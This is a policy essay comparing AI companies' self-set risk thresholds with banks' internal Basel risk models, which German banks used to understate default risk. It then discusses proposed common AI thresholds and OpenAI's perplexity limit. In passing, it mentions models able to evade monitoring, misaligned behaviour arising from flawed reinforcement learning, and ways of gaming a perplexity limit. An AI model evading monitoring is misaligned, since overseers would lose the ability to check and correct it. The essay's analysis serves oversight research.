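The EU, California and New York let AI companies write their own risk thresholds and then hold the companies to them. Bank regulators have similarly relied on banks to measure their own risk since 2007, and the results are much easier to judge. Some borrowers default every year, so economists can compare the risk that banks reported with what happened to the loans.

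### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, not money it owes depositors and other lenders. Losses on loans come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. Regulators set a minimum because banks would often choose to hold less than is good for everyone else, partly in the expectation that governments will protect depositors or rescue a large bank.

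The international rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. Its 1988 rules sorted loans into a few broad classes and set a fixed capital requirement for each. Banks had to hold €8 of capital against a typical €100 loan to a company, whether the company was safe or risky, which rewarded them for lending to risky companies that paid more interest.

Basel II, which arrived in 2007, let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. The Committee's formula turns this estimate into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by the weight. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* says the idea was that banks would develop the models, and supervisors would spot-check them but otherwise leave banks alone. German supervisors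 went further and approved each model before a bank could use it to calculate its capital requirement. The bank also had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

The table shows the capital required for an unsecured loan of €100 million under a simple version of the formula. The estimates and weights come from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

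| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate (fixed charge) | 100% | €8.00 million |
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.09 million |
| 0.49% | 73% | €5.85 million |
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.19 million |

If the borrower's true chance of default is 0.49%, a bank that reports 0.38% saves €660,000 of capital on this loan. If it does the same across its loan book, the capital that should support €1 billion of lending will support about €1.13 billion. The two estimates differ by roughly one default a year per thousand borrowers, so nobody could tell from a single borrower which was right.

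Banks had less freedom under these rules than AI companies have under theirs. The regulator's formula set how much capital a bank needed for a given chance of default, such as 1%. Banks supplied only the measurement, which seems the safest part of a test to borrow.

### What German banks reported and what happened

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 had chosen to use their own risk models. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, the same bank therefore reported risk estimates for loans where the estimates determined how much capital it had to hold and for loans where they did not yet count. The second group of loans became the comparison group.

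| Average across the 45 banks | Estimate sets the capital | Estimate doesn't count yet |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults in a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual defaults in a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight, using the same formula | 49% | 59% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks predicted too few defaults in all five years when their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. When the estimates didn't affect required capital, the predictions were about right in the first year and slightly too high after that.

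The two groups contain different borrowers, so the averages alone don't prove much. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year, but only one bank's estimate counted towards its capital. The estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they had reported. They charged higher rates on the loans that they had told the supervisor were safer, even when comparing loans to the same company in the same year. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the register doesn't record interest rates. Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only about 12,000 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records.

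Banks also understated risk most where doing so most reduced the capital they had to hold. The capital formula is steepest for very safe borrowers, so a small reduction in the estimated default rate cuts required capital by a large proportion. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. Banks held €1.90 of capital per €100 of these loans, but the formula would have required €6.10 at the actual rate. In the riskiest quarter, they held €13.50 and would have needed €14.30. Banks with less spare capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with more. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found the same pattern in loans that several banks had made jointly, where the bias could reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets by up to 20%.

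Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the German banks' total capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Banks could understate risk without falsifying any numbers. A loan officer who has a bad feeling about a company's managers, for example, can leave it out of the model. Banks did not change the estimates on their existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, and the bias was worst in loans made after the reform. The bias could also arise innocently. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model will tend to offer the best terms and win, so banks end up with the loans they have misjudged. But a bank would presumably not charge extra interest for a risk it had failed to see.

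Behn and colleagues say they have no evidence of regulatory capture, though their results are consistent with it. Supervisors may just have been outmatched, since they had hundreds of models to check, checked them one at a time, and couldn't see the interest rates. Either way, the public was less protected than intended, so ruling out capture would not show that reliance is working.

### Evidence in the models' favour

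Internal models can still be better than the rules they replaced. *Do banks' internal Basel risk estimates reflect risk?* (Barakova and Palvia, 2014) used American supervisory data and found that risk weights from banks' own models tracked loan performance closely, while the fixed weights of the 1988 rules did not. This is compatible with the German result, because a bank can rank its borrowers correctly and still report too little risk for all of them. The German models used to set capital were slightly better than the others at separating good borrowers from bad.

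Korsgaard (2019), in *Risk and Risk Weights*, takes a "more sanguine view". He found that risk weights explained about half of the variation in the losses that 48 large European banks projected in a 2018 stress test. The banks made those projections themselves, possibly with the same models that produced the weights. He therefore also compared the weights with a measure of risk based on share prices, and again found a clear relationship. But the share-price measure predicted losses better than the weights did, especially for banks that used internal models.

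The most encouraging evidence comes from a recent European Banking Authority (EBA) staff paper, *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, in which Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) examined loans to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. On average, banks predicted about 1.5 times as many defaults as occurred. Because an average can hide banks that underestimate their risk, they also tested each bank's rating grades separately. By their most realistic method, about 3% of lending was in grades where the estimate was too low. A stricter test found 16.7%, but it assumes defaults are unconnected, and companies tend to fail together in a bad year. Correcting these estimates would lower the banks' main capital ratio by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

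That is a large improvement on the German findings, although the types of loan differ and the newer data include no financial crisis like the one in 2008. It also took regulators a great deal of work. The EBA began a programme to repair the models in 2016, and the European Central Bank later ran more than 200 on-site examinations with about 100 staff. Banks were due to finish most of the changes by January 2022, but the EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) shows that some were still unfinished in September 2025. Supervisors judged 10% to 13% of estimates in several portfolios to be unjustifiably low, but rarely judged more than 5% to be unjustifiably high. Low estimates favour the bank, so this imbalance suggests that some of the remaining mistakes may not be honest ones.

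The later studies are only weak support for letting banks measure their own risk. They suggest that this can work after a decade of intrusive supervision, with plenty of data to check the banks' estimates against.

### A floor under the models

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee limited banks' use of their own risk models. Its *High-level summary of Basel III reforms* (2017) presents the reforms as a response to weaknesses in the earlier rules. The reforms include an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

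A bank might need €100 million of capital under the standard method. If it calculates €80 million using its own models, it holds €80 million. If it calculates €50 million, it has to hold €72.5 million. The bank can still benefit from using its own models, but they can lower its capital requirement by at most 27.5%.

The floor prevents extreme results but does not correct smaller biases. The German banks' average risk weight was 49% for loans under their own models and about 62% for loans under the standard method. The first figure is roughly 80% of the second, so on those figures the floor would not have applied. The comparison is rough because the loans differ and the Committee has since revised the standard method. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so higher figures for other portfolios can offset a very low figure for one.

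The floor also has a drawback. When it applies, a bank whose loans are very safe has to hold the same capital as one that only claims they are, and neither gains from a more accurate model. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) found that the existing penalties for inaccurate models were too weak to discourage underreporting, and its analysis suggests that the recent Basel revisions may make truthful reporting harder to obtain.

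Nearly twenty years after Basel II, governments have still not fully adopted the floor, the remedy for Basel II's best-documented flaw. The EU put it into law in 2024, according to ISLA's *Basel III*. The UK plans to start on 1 January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). American proposals would not apply the floor to market risk, where banks could still use internal models, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

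### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aircraft certification shows what can go wrong when a firm checks its own measurements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

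An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development without sending the FAA certification documents that detailed the change. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they didn't. The House transportation committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault, while the safety analysis assumed about four. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of that result and didn't report it.

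In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary still defended delegation, concluding that the system was effective and had contributed to a very good safety record. Congress kept delegation when it changed the law that December, but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on the agency's behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those employees' work.

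Under the AI certification scheme in *Certified Safe*, the company would also run its own experiments. Boeing's case shows the risk of changes made after the regulator has formed its view. AISI had a mild version of this problem when Claude Mythos Preview improved between its two tests.

### When the law prefers outside standards

By law, US federal agencies rely on standards from outside government by default. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires them to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be impractical or illegal. An agency that writes its own standard instead has to explain why to the White House budget office, which sets out the details in Circular A-119, last revised in 2016. NIST, which houses the US testing centre, coordinates the policy.

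This isn't an instruction to borrow from AI companies, because the circular requires a consensus body to be open to interested parties, balance their interests, and give objectors a fair hearing and a right of appeal. One company's safety framework meets none of those conditions. A group made up only of AI companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would struggle to meet the requirement for balance.

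The circular also separates methods from limits. Agencies keep the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much protection the public should have. They should look to consensus standards for test methods that show whether a product meets those limits. American officials have worked under this distinction for decades, and it is nearly the same as the one in the theory of reliance.

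A consensus standard can still favour industry, because committees take years, the work is mostly unpaid, and large companies can afford to send people. But a smaller company or a critic can at least see the draft and object to it, which only a small group could do with the White House's testing framework.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Writers on AI governance often look to finance for ideas. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* warns that AI developers risk reinventing methods that financial and other risk managers already have. That's good advice about techniques, but finance also shows that good techniques can become unreliable once money depends on the results.

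Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, compares AI governance today with bank regulation before 2008. He points out that discovering a risk doesn't mean anyone will act on it, and that reviewing models one by one can miss dangers building up across the industry. The German supervisors had the second problem, because a bias that was hard to see in one model was obvious across 45 banks. Mehta thinks the reforms after 2008 addressed both problems in banking, but that seems too generous for banks' own risk models, because the EBA's repairs are unfinished.

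Banks and AI companies are most alike in their incentives. A bank that estimates its risk as lower needs less capital, and an AI company whose model scores lower on a test needs fewer safeguards and can release the model sooner. Both also make many small judgements that outsiders can't easily see. An AI company can put a little less effort into elicitation, much as a loan officer can leave out a bad impression of a borrower.

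AI has no comparison as clean as two banks assessing the same borrower, but the tests of GPT-6 Astra come fairly close, and the evidence from them is mixed. OpenAI volunteered its highest rating for hacking, the opposite of what the German banks did. But AISI found a problem with the model's behaviour that OpenAI's most similar test had missed. One model and two different tests aren't enough to establish a bias. A regulator could learn more by routinely rerunning a company's own tests and checking whether the company's scores are lower when more depends on them.

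The comparison between banks and AI companies is weakest on data. Behn and colleagues took several years and used nearly 300,000 loan records to show that banks' risk estimates were wrong, and they could do so because thousands of borrowers defaulted. A similar error by an AI company might be impossible to demonstrate. If a company sets its threshold for biological weapons in the wrong place, there may be no sign of it for years, and then a catastrophe. AI testers have results for lesser abilities, such as whether a model can take over a simulated network, but these don't show how likely real harm is.

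The lack of data also makes the output floor hard to copy. The floor works because banks have a standard method to fall back on. AI companies have no equivalent, and a minimum common threshold would have to provide one.

Government AI testers have one advantage over the German supervisors, who mostly examined the banks' models and data. AISI can run its own private tests on the AI model itself. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors would have done much better by writing the risk models themselves, because banks change their behaviour to suit a rule once they know it. Private tests should help with this problem because they are harder to prepare for, though a company can still train its model for tests of that general kind.

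Bank supervisors, however, had more power than their AI counterparts do. They could refuse to approve a model, and the bank then had to keep using the standard method. AISI, the US centre and the EU's AI Office can't make a company wait for approval in this way.

Banks also hold capital so that they can absorb losses nobody predicted. *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk lessons from trading post*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI companies similarly be required to set money aside in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned. This would make risky models more expensive to develop, and the money could compensate victims of smaller accidents. But if the companies estimated the risk themselves, they would have the same reason as the German banks to underestimate it. No reserve could undo an engineered pandemic, whereas a bank that underestimates its losses can sometimes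 raise more capital afterwards.

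## A proposal for common thresholds based on expected harm

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed something like the banks' output floor for AI companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, written through a mentoring programme for AI safety research, adapts the companies' wording into common minimum thresholds for cyberattack, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. It also proposes a shared way to measure whether a model has crossed them. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

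### One model, several cyber thresholds

| Company | Level | When a model reaches it | Compared with what people could do without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | | |
| Google DeepMind | Its only level | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Yes |
| OpenAI | High | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | No |
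| OpenAI | Critical | The level OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra | No |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add. Suppose a company builds a model that can break into reasonably hardened networks by itself, but gives it only to 50 vetted security firms. The model is High under OpenAI's definition as soon as it can do this. It may not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, because use by 50 vetted firms would probably not add much harm.

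Anterola and colleagues think these two thresholds describe roughly the same danger, so a common minimum is feasible at that level. They don't yet see a way to agree on one at the Critical level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies.

Two models from April 2026 show the effect of a missing threshold. According to OpenAI's documents, GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated it High, added safeguards and started a vetted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and would also have met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic restricted it purely at its own discretion.

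### How the expected-harm calculation works

To put the thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm a model would add in a year. For each type of attack, they use this formula:

*Expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per success*

They calculate the expected harm from each type of attack with and without AI, subtract the second figure from the first, and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a factor for how openly the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. It is lower if only vetted customers can use the model, and can be higher for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

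Phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password, is the paper's largest category by number of attacks. The paper assumes that without AI there would be 80 million attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion a year.

Suppose a model increases the number of attempts by 5%, to 84 million. Expected harm rises to $84 billion, so the model has added $4 billion. If the model also raises the chance of success from 10% to 11%, expected harm rises to $92.4 billion, and the model has added $12.4 billion. The chance of success is very hard to measure, yet a change of one percentage point roughly triples the estimate of added harm.

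The full calculation covers ten types of attack, which together cause $500 billion of harm a year without AI. Anterola and colleagues estimate that publicly releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. They compare this with the $1 billion of damage that defines a catastrophe in the California and New York laws. To stay below $1 billion, a company would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be under public release.

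The table shows how the result moves. The last column is $1 billion divided by the added harm.

| Assumption | Added harm if public | Exposure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
| Defenders' own AI cancels half the added harm from low-skill attacks | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
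| Defenders' own AI cancels all of it | $18.3 billion | 5.5% |

The verdict on public release stays the same under all of these changes. Even the lowest estimate of cybercrime, combined with a perfect defence against low-skill attacks, leaves about $3.7 billion in expected harm. The verdict on vetted access is much less stable because it depends on whether the company's customer checks let through 1% or 5% of the danger, and nobody has good data on that.

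But the conclusion about public release is robust partly because $1 billion is a very low threshold here. A model would reach it by raising the assumed cost of cybercrime by 0.2%. Older chatbots may have reached it years ago by helping criminals write convincing emails. The state laws also apply their figure to a single incident, whereas this calculation adds up a year of mostly small thefts. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat $1 billion as a rough reference point. The method therefore seems more useful for comparing ways to release the same model than for deciding which models are dangerous.

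### From a harm estimate to a capability threshold

Under the common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber, a model would need stronger safeguards if it completed The Last Ones even once, using a fixed computing budget, fixed software and a number of attempts chosen in advance. No model had done this before 2026, and they argue that a change from never completing it to sometimes doing so is harder to dispute than a particular success rate. The proposal doesn't use the dollar figures.

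They take this approach from a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommended that estimates of harm help determine where to set capability thresholds. The estimates would not directly decide whether a company may release a model. This is sensible because testers can agree far more easily on whether a model took over a network than on how much crime would follow.

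Here, though, the harm estimate has little influence on the capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues say their minimum would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The estimate gives a reason to care about models that can take over networks, but it doesn't determine how much of that ability a model should be allowed to have.

The rule also has a statistical flaw. A model crosses the line only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero, a condition meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the type of interval the proposal uses, any success puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts puts it at about 0.3%, so a single lucky run still decides the result. A model that truly succeeds 2% of the time would cross the line in 18% of tests with 10 attempts and in 87% of tests with 100.

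One fix is to require the lower end to be above, say, 5%. Mythos Preview would still cross the line. GPT-5.5 would cross it with the 3 successes that AISI reported, but not with the 2 in OpenAI's count. So the fix would bring back the arguments over a specific number that the simple rule was meant to avoid.

Two models had also crossed this minimum three months before the paper came out. Anterola and colleagues want higher levels for finding and exploiting flaws without help and for breaking into hardened networks, but they don't say what score a model would need to reach either level. Their paper predates AISI's Zero Energy range, which is an obvious candidate for testing the top level if someone adds a team of defenders.

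### Why biology yields no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula and measure harm in casualties. An attacker has to complete several stages, from planning to delivery, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. AI models already help a lot with planning, but this has a limited effect while the hands-on stages remain hard. If an attacker's plans are already sound half the time, even perfect planning advice can only double the overall chance.

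That is less reassuring if an attacker can try several routes through a stage. Two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance that at least one works. Laboratory automation may also be making the hands-on stages easier.

The larger problem is that nobody can observe any of the three inputs for sophisticated biological attacks. Researchers can survey cybercrime victims and count breaches, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, and their chance of success and number of casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate these inputs, but there are no outcomes to check the estimates against.

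Company trials don't fill the gap. In Anthropic's tests of how much its models help people write protocols, scores with Claude Opus 4 were 1.82 times as high as without it. Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, just short of the twofold improvement Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without margins of error, so the whole pattern could be noise.

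Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a threshold would require. Experts would have to estimate how much a model helps at each hands-on stage, and the model would cross the threshold if the combined estimate, allowing for uncertainty, was something like a doubling of the chance of success. Nobody has published such estimates, though the group that FAR.AI leads for the EU is working on the problem.

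Agreeing on wording would not have solved this. The lower biological thresholds of all three companies are worded similarly. But in April 2026 Anthropic said that its higher threshold, read very literally, covered Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already", and that this reading missed the risks the policy was about. A government that had copied the wording would have had a threshold that Anthropic itself declined to apply as written.

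### Measuring the speed of AI research

Automated AI research has no history from which to estimate harm, so Anterola and colleagues use the rate of progress instead. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate over a year, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. OpenAI's is developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, sustained "for several months". Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates.

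If "several months" means three, the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds represent the same amount of extra progress. Anthropic's threshold of a year at double speed produces two years of progress, one more than normal. OpenAI's threshold of three months at five times the normal speed produces 15 months of progress, which is also a year more than normal. Anterola and colleagues propose OpenAI's version as the common minimum.

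They try it on Mythos Preview with Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is 43.6 points a year.
- Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
- 43.6 divided by 16.4 is about 2.7, so Mythos Preview is well short of five.

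Here the answer depends heavily on which company's wording becomes the minimum. Progress at 2.7 times the old rate is faster than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, though it had lasted only four months and the scores don't show how much of it AI caused. If it had continued for a year, it could have met Anthropic's threshold without meeting the common one. Anterola and colleagues chose the version that takes the most advanced capabilities to trigger because every company could accept it, but that choice makes the minimum weaker.

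A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release. Even without a delay, an acceleration shows up in the scores only after the model that could cause the next one already exists.

### Does the proposal escape the companies' influence?

The formula makes explicit a judgement that words such as "severe" conceal, namely how much harm is acceptable. Anyone who thinks criminals will succeed more often than the formula assumes can change that input and see how the result changes. A fixed minimum also doesn't move when industry practice does. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let them all loosen their standards together.

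The companies still determine which dangers the proposal covers. Anterola and colleagues include only the three risks that the main companies track, which leaves out persuasion. There is no common minimum where only one company has a threshold, as at the Critical level, and for AI research the proposal adopts the least demanding wording. The better-founded parts come from public bodies, with the cyber range taken from AISI and the harm benchmark, despite the mismatch, from two state legislatures. A stronger version would start with a level of harm chosen by a legislature and refer to the companies' wording only afterwards.

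Anterola and colleagues rely on their own estimates, but this is a less serious objection than it might seem because they are open about it. They chose the number and success rate of each type of attack to make the total match the $500 billion, and they cite no source for the release factors. They call the figures illustrative and say that surveys, incident data and audits should replace them.

Companies have most of the information needed for better figures, because the release factor depends on how often a company's identity checks fail and how often users get round its safeguards. If 1.5% were acceptable and 2% were not, a company would have much the same reason to report a low number as the German banks did. Independent auditors could measure some of these rates, but no public body currently has the power to enforce a common minimum across companies.

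### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different common measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't involve harm or any particular dangerous skill.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of one, in a huge amount of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

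Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. This is a good argument for a general measure, since a list of dangerous skills can't include one that nobody has thought of. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he suggests that developers agree not to cross a limit until people can better understand and monitor AI, and that they define the necessary improvement in advance.

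He also published OpenAI's scores for its models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't.

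### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

He mainly objects that perplexity doesn't capture what models learn during reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which developers reward them for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

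OpenAI's published scores support him. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase that welcomes the measure, points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all the progress of those years.

Kaplan also says that a company could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. He says a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

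Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe one way to game a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter, yet it could still be extremely capable. That trick would be easy to spot, but subtler ones might need expert auditors. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress could jump if the limit ended. They still support the proposal as a first step, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

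### A measure that would bind the companies proposing it

OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to obey any limit they agreed on, so both have an interest in how it is measured. The comparison between companies is already disputed. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. The second model's loss per token is 23% lower. At a loss of around 0.7 per token, a 23% reduction is 0.16, about as much as OpenAI's models now improve in a year.

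A simple limit per token would therefore tend to stop Anthropic sooner, which gives Anthropic a reason to object beyond the ones Kaplan lists. Kaplan could still be right, since Pachocki himself acknowledged, as Larsen and colleagues note, that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses progress outside pretraining. The alternative score Kaplan uses is Anthropic's own, so each company is basing its argument on a measure it already controls.

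Neither company is simply asking for a lenient rule. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress by publishing the scores, and the limit would restrict its own best models. But the limit could also help OpenAI, which argues that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules.

The proposal could also become part of government policy. Altman has linked it to the White House accord, in which the companies promised to develop safety standards. If officials adopted perplexity on that basis, they would be borrowing the measure, and quite possibly the limit, from the companies it was meant to restrain.

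Some of this would be easy to fix. Cotra and Denain report that OpenAI calculated its scores on text from its own codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common set of text. AISI or the US centre could keep that text private, as AISI does with its hacking tasks, and calculate the loss per character so that using more tokens gives no advantage. The tester would need access to a version of each model from before reinforcement learning. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. A similar arrangement would let outsiders check the measurement, though someone would still have to choose the limit.

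Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would pay at least as much attention to two other measures as to perplexity: how much of the work of building new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI. Both are closer than perplexity to OpenAI's stated concerns. OpenAI would also require better monitoring before raising the limit, but neither company has yet proposed a number for that improvement.
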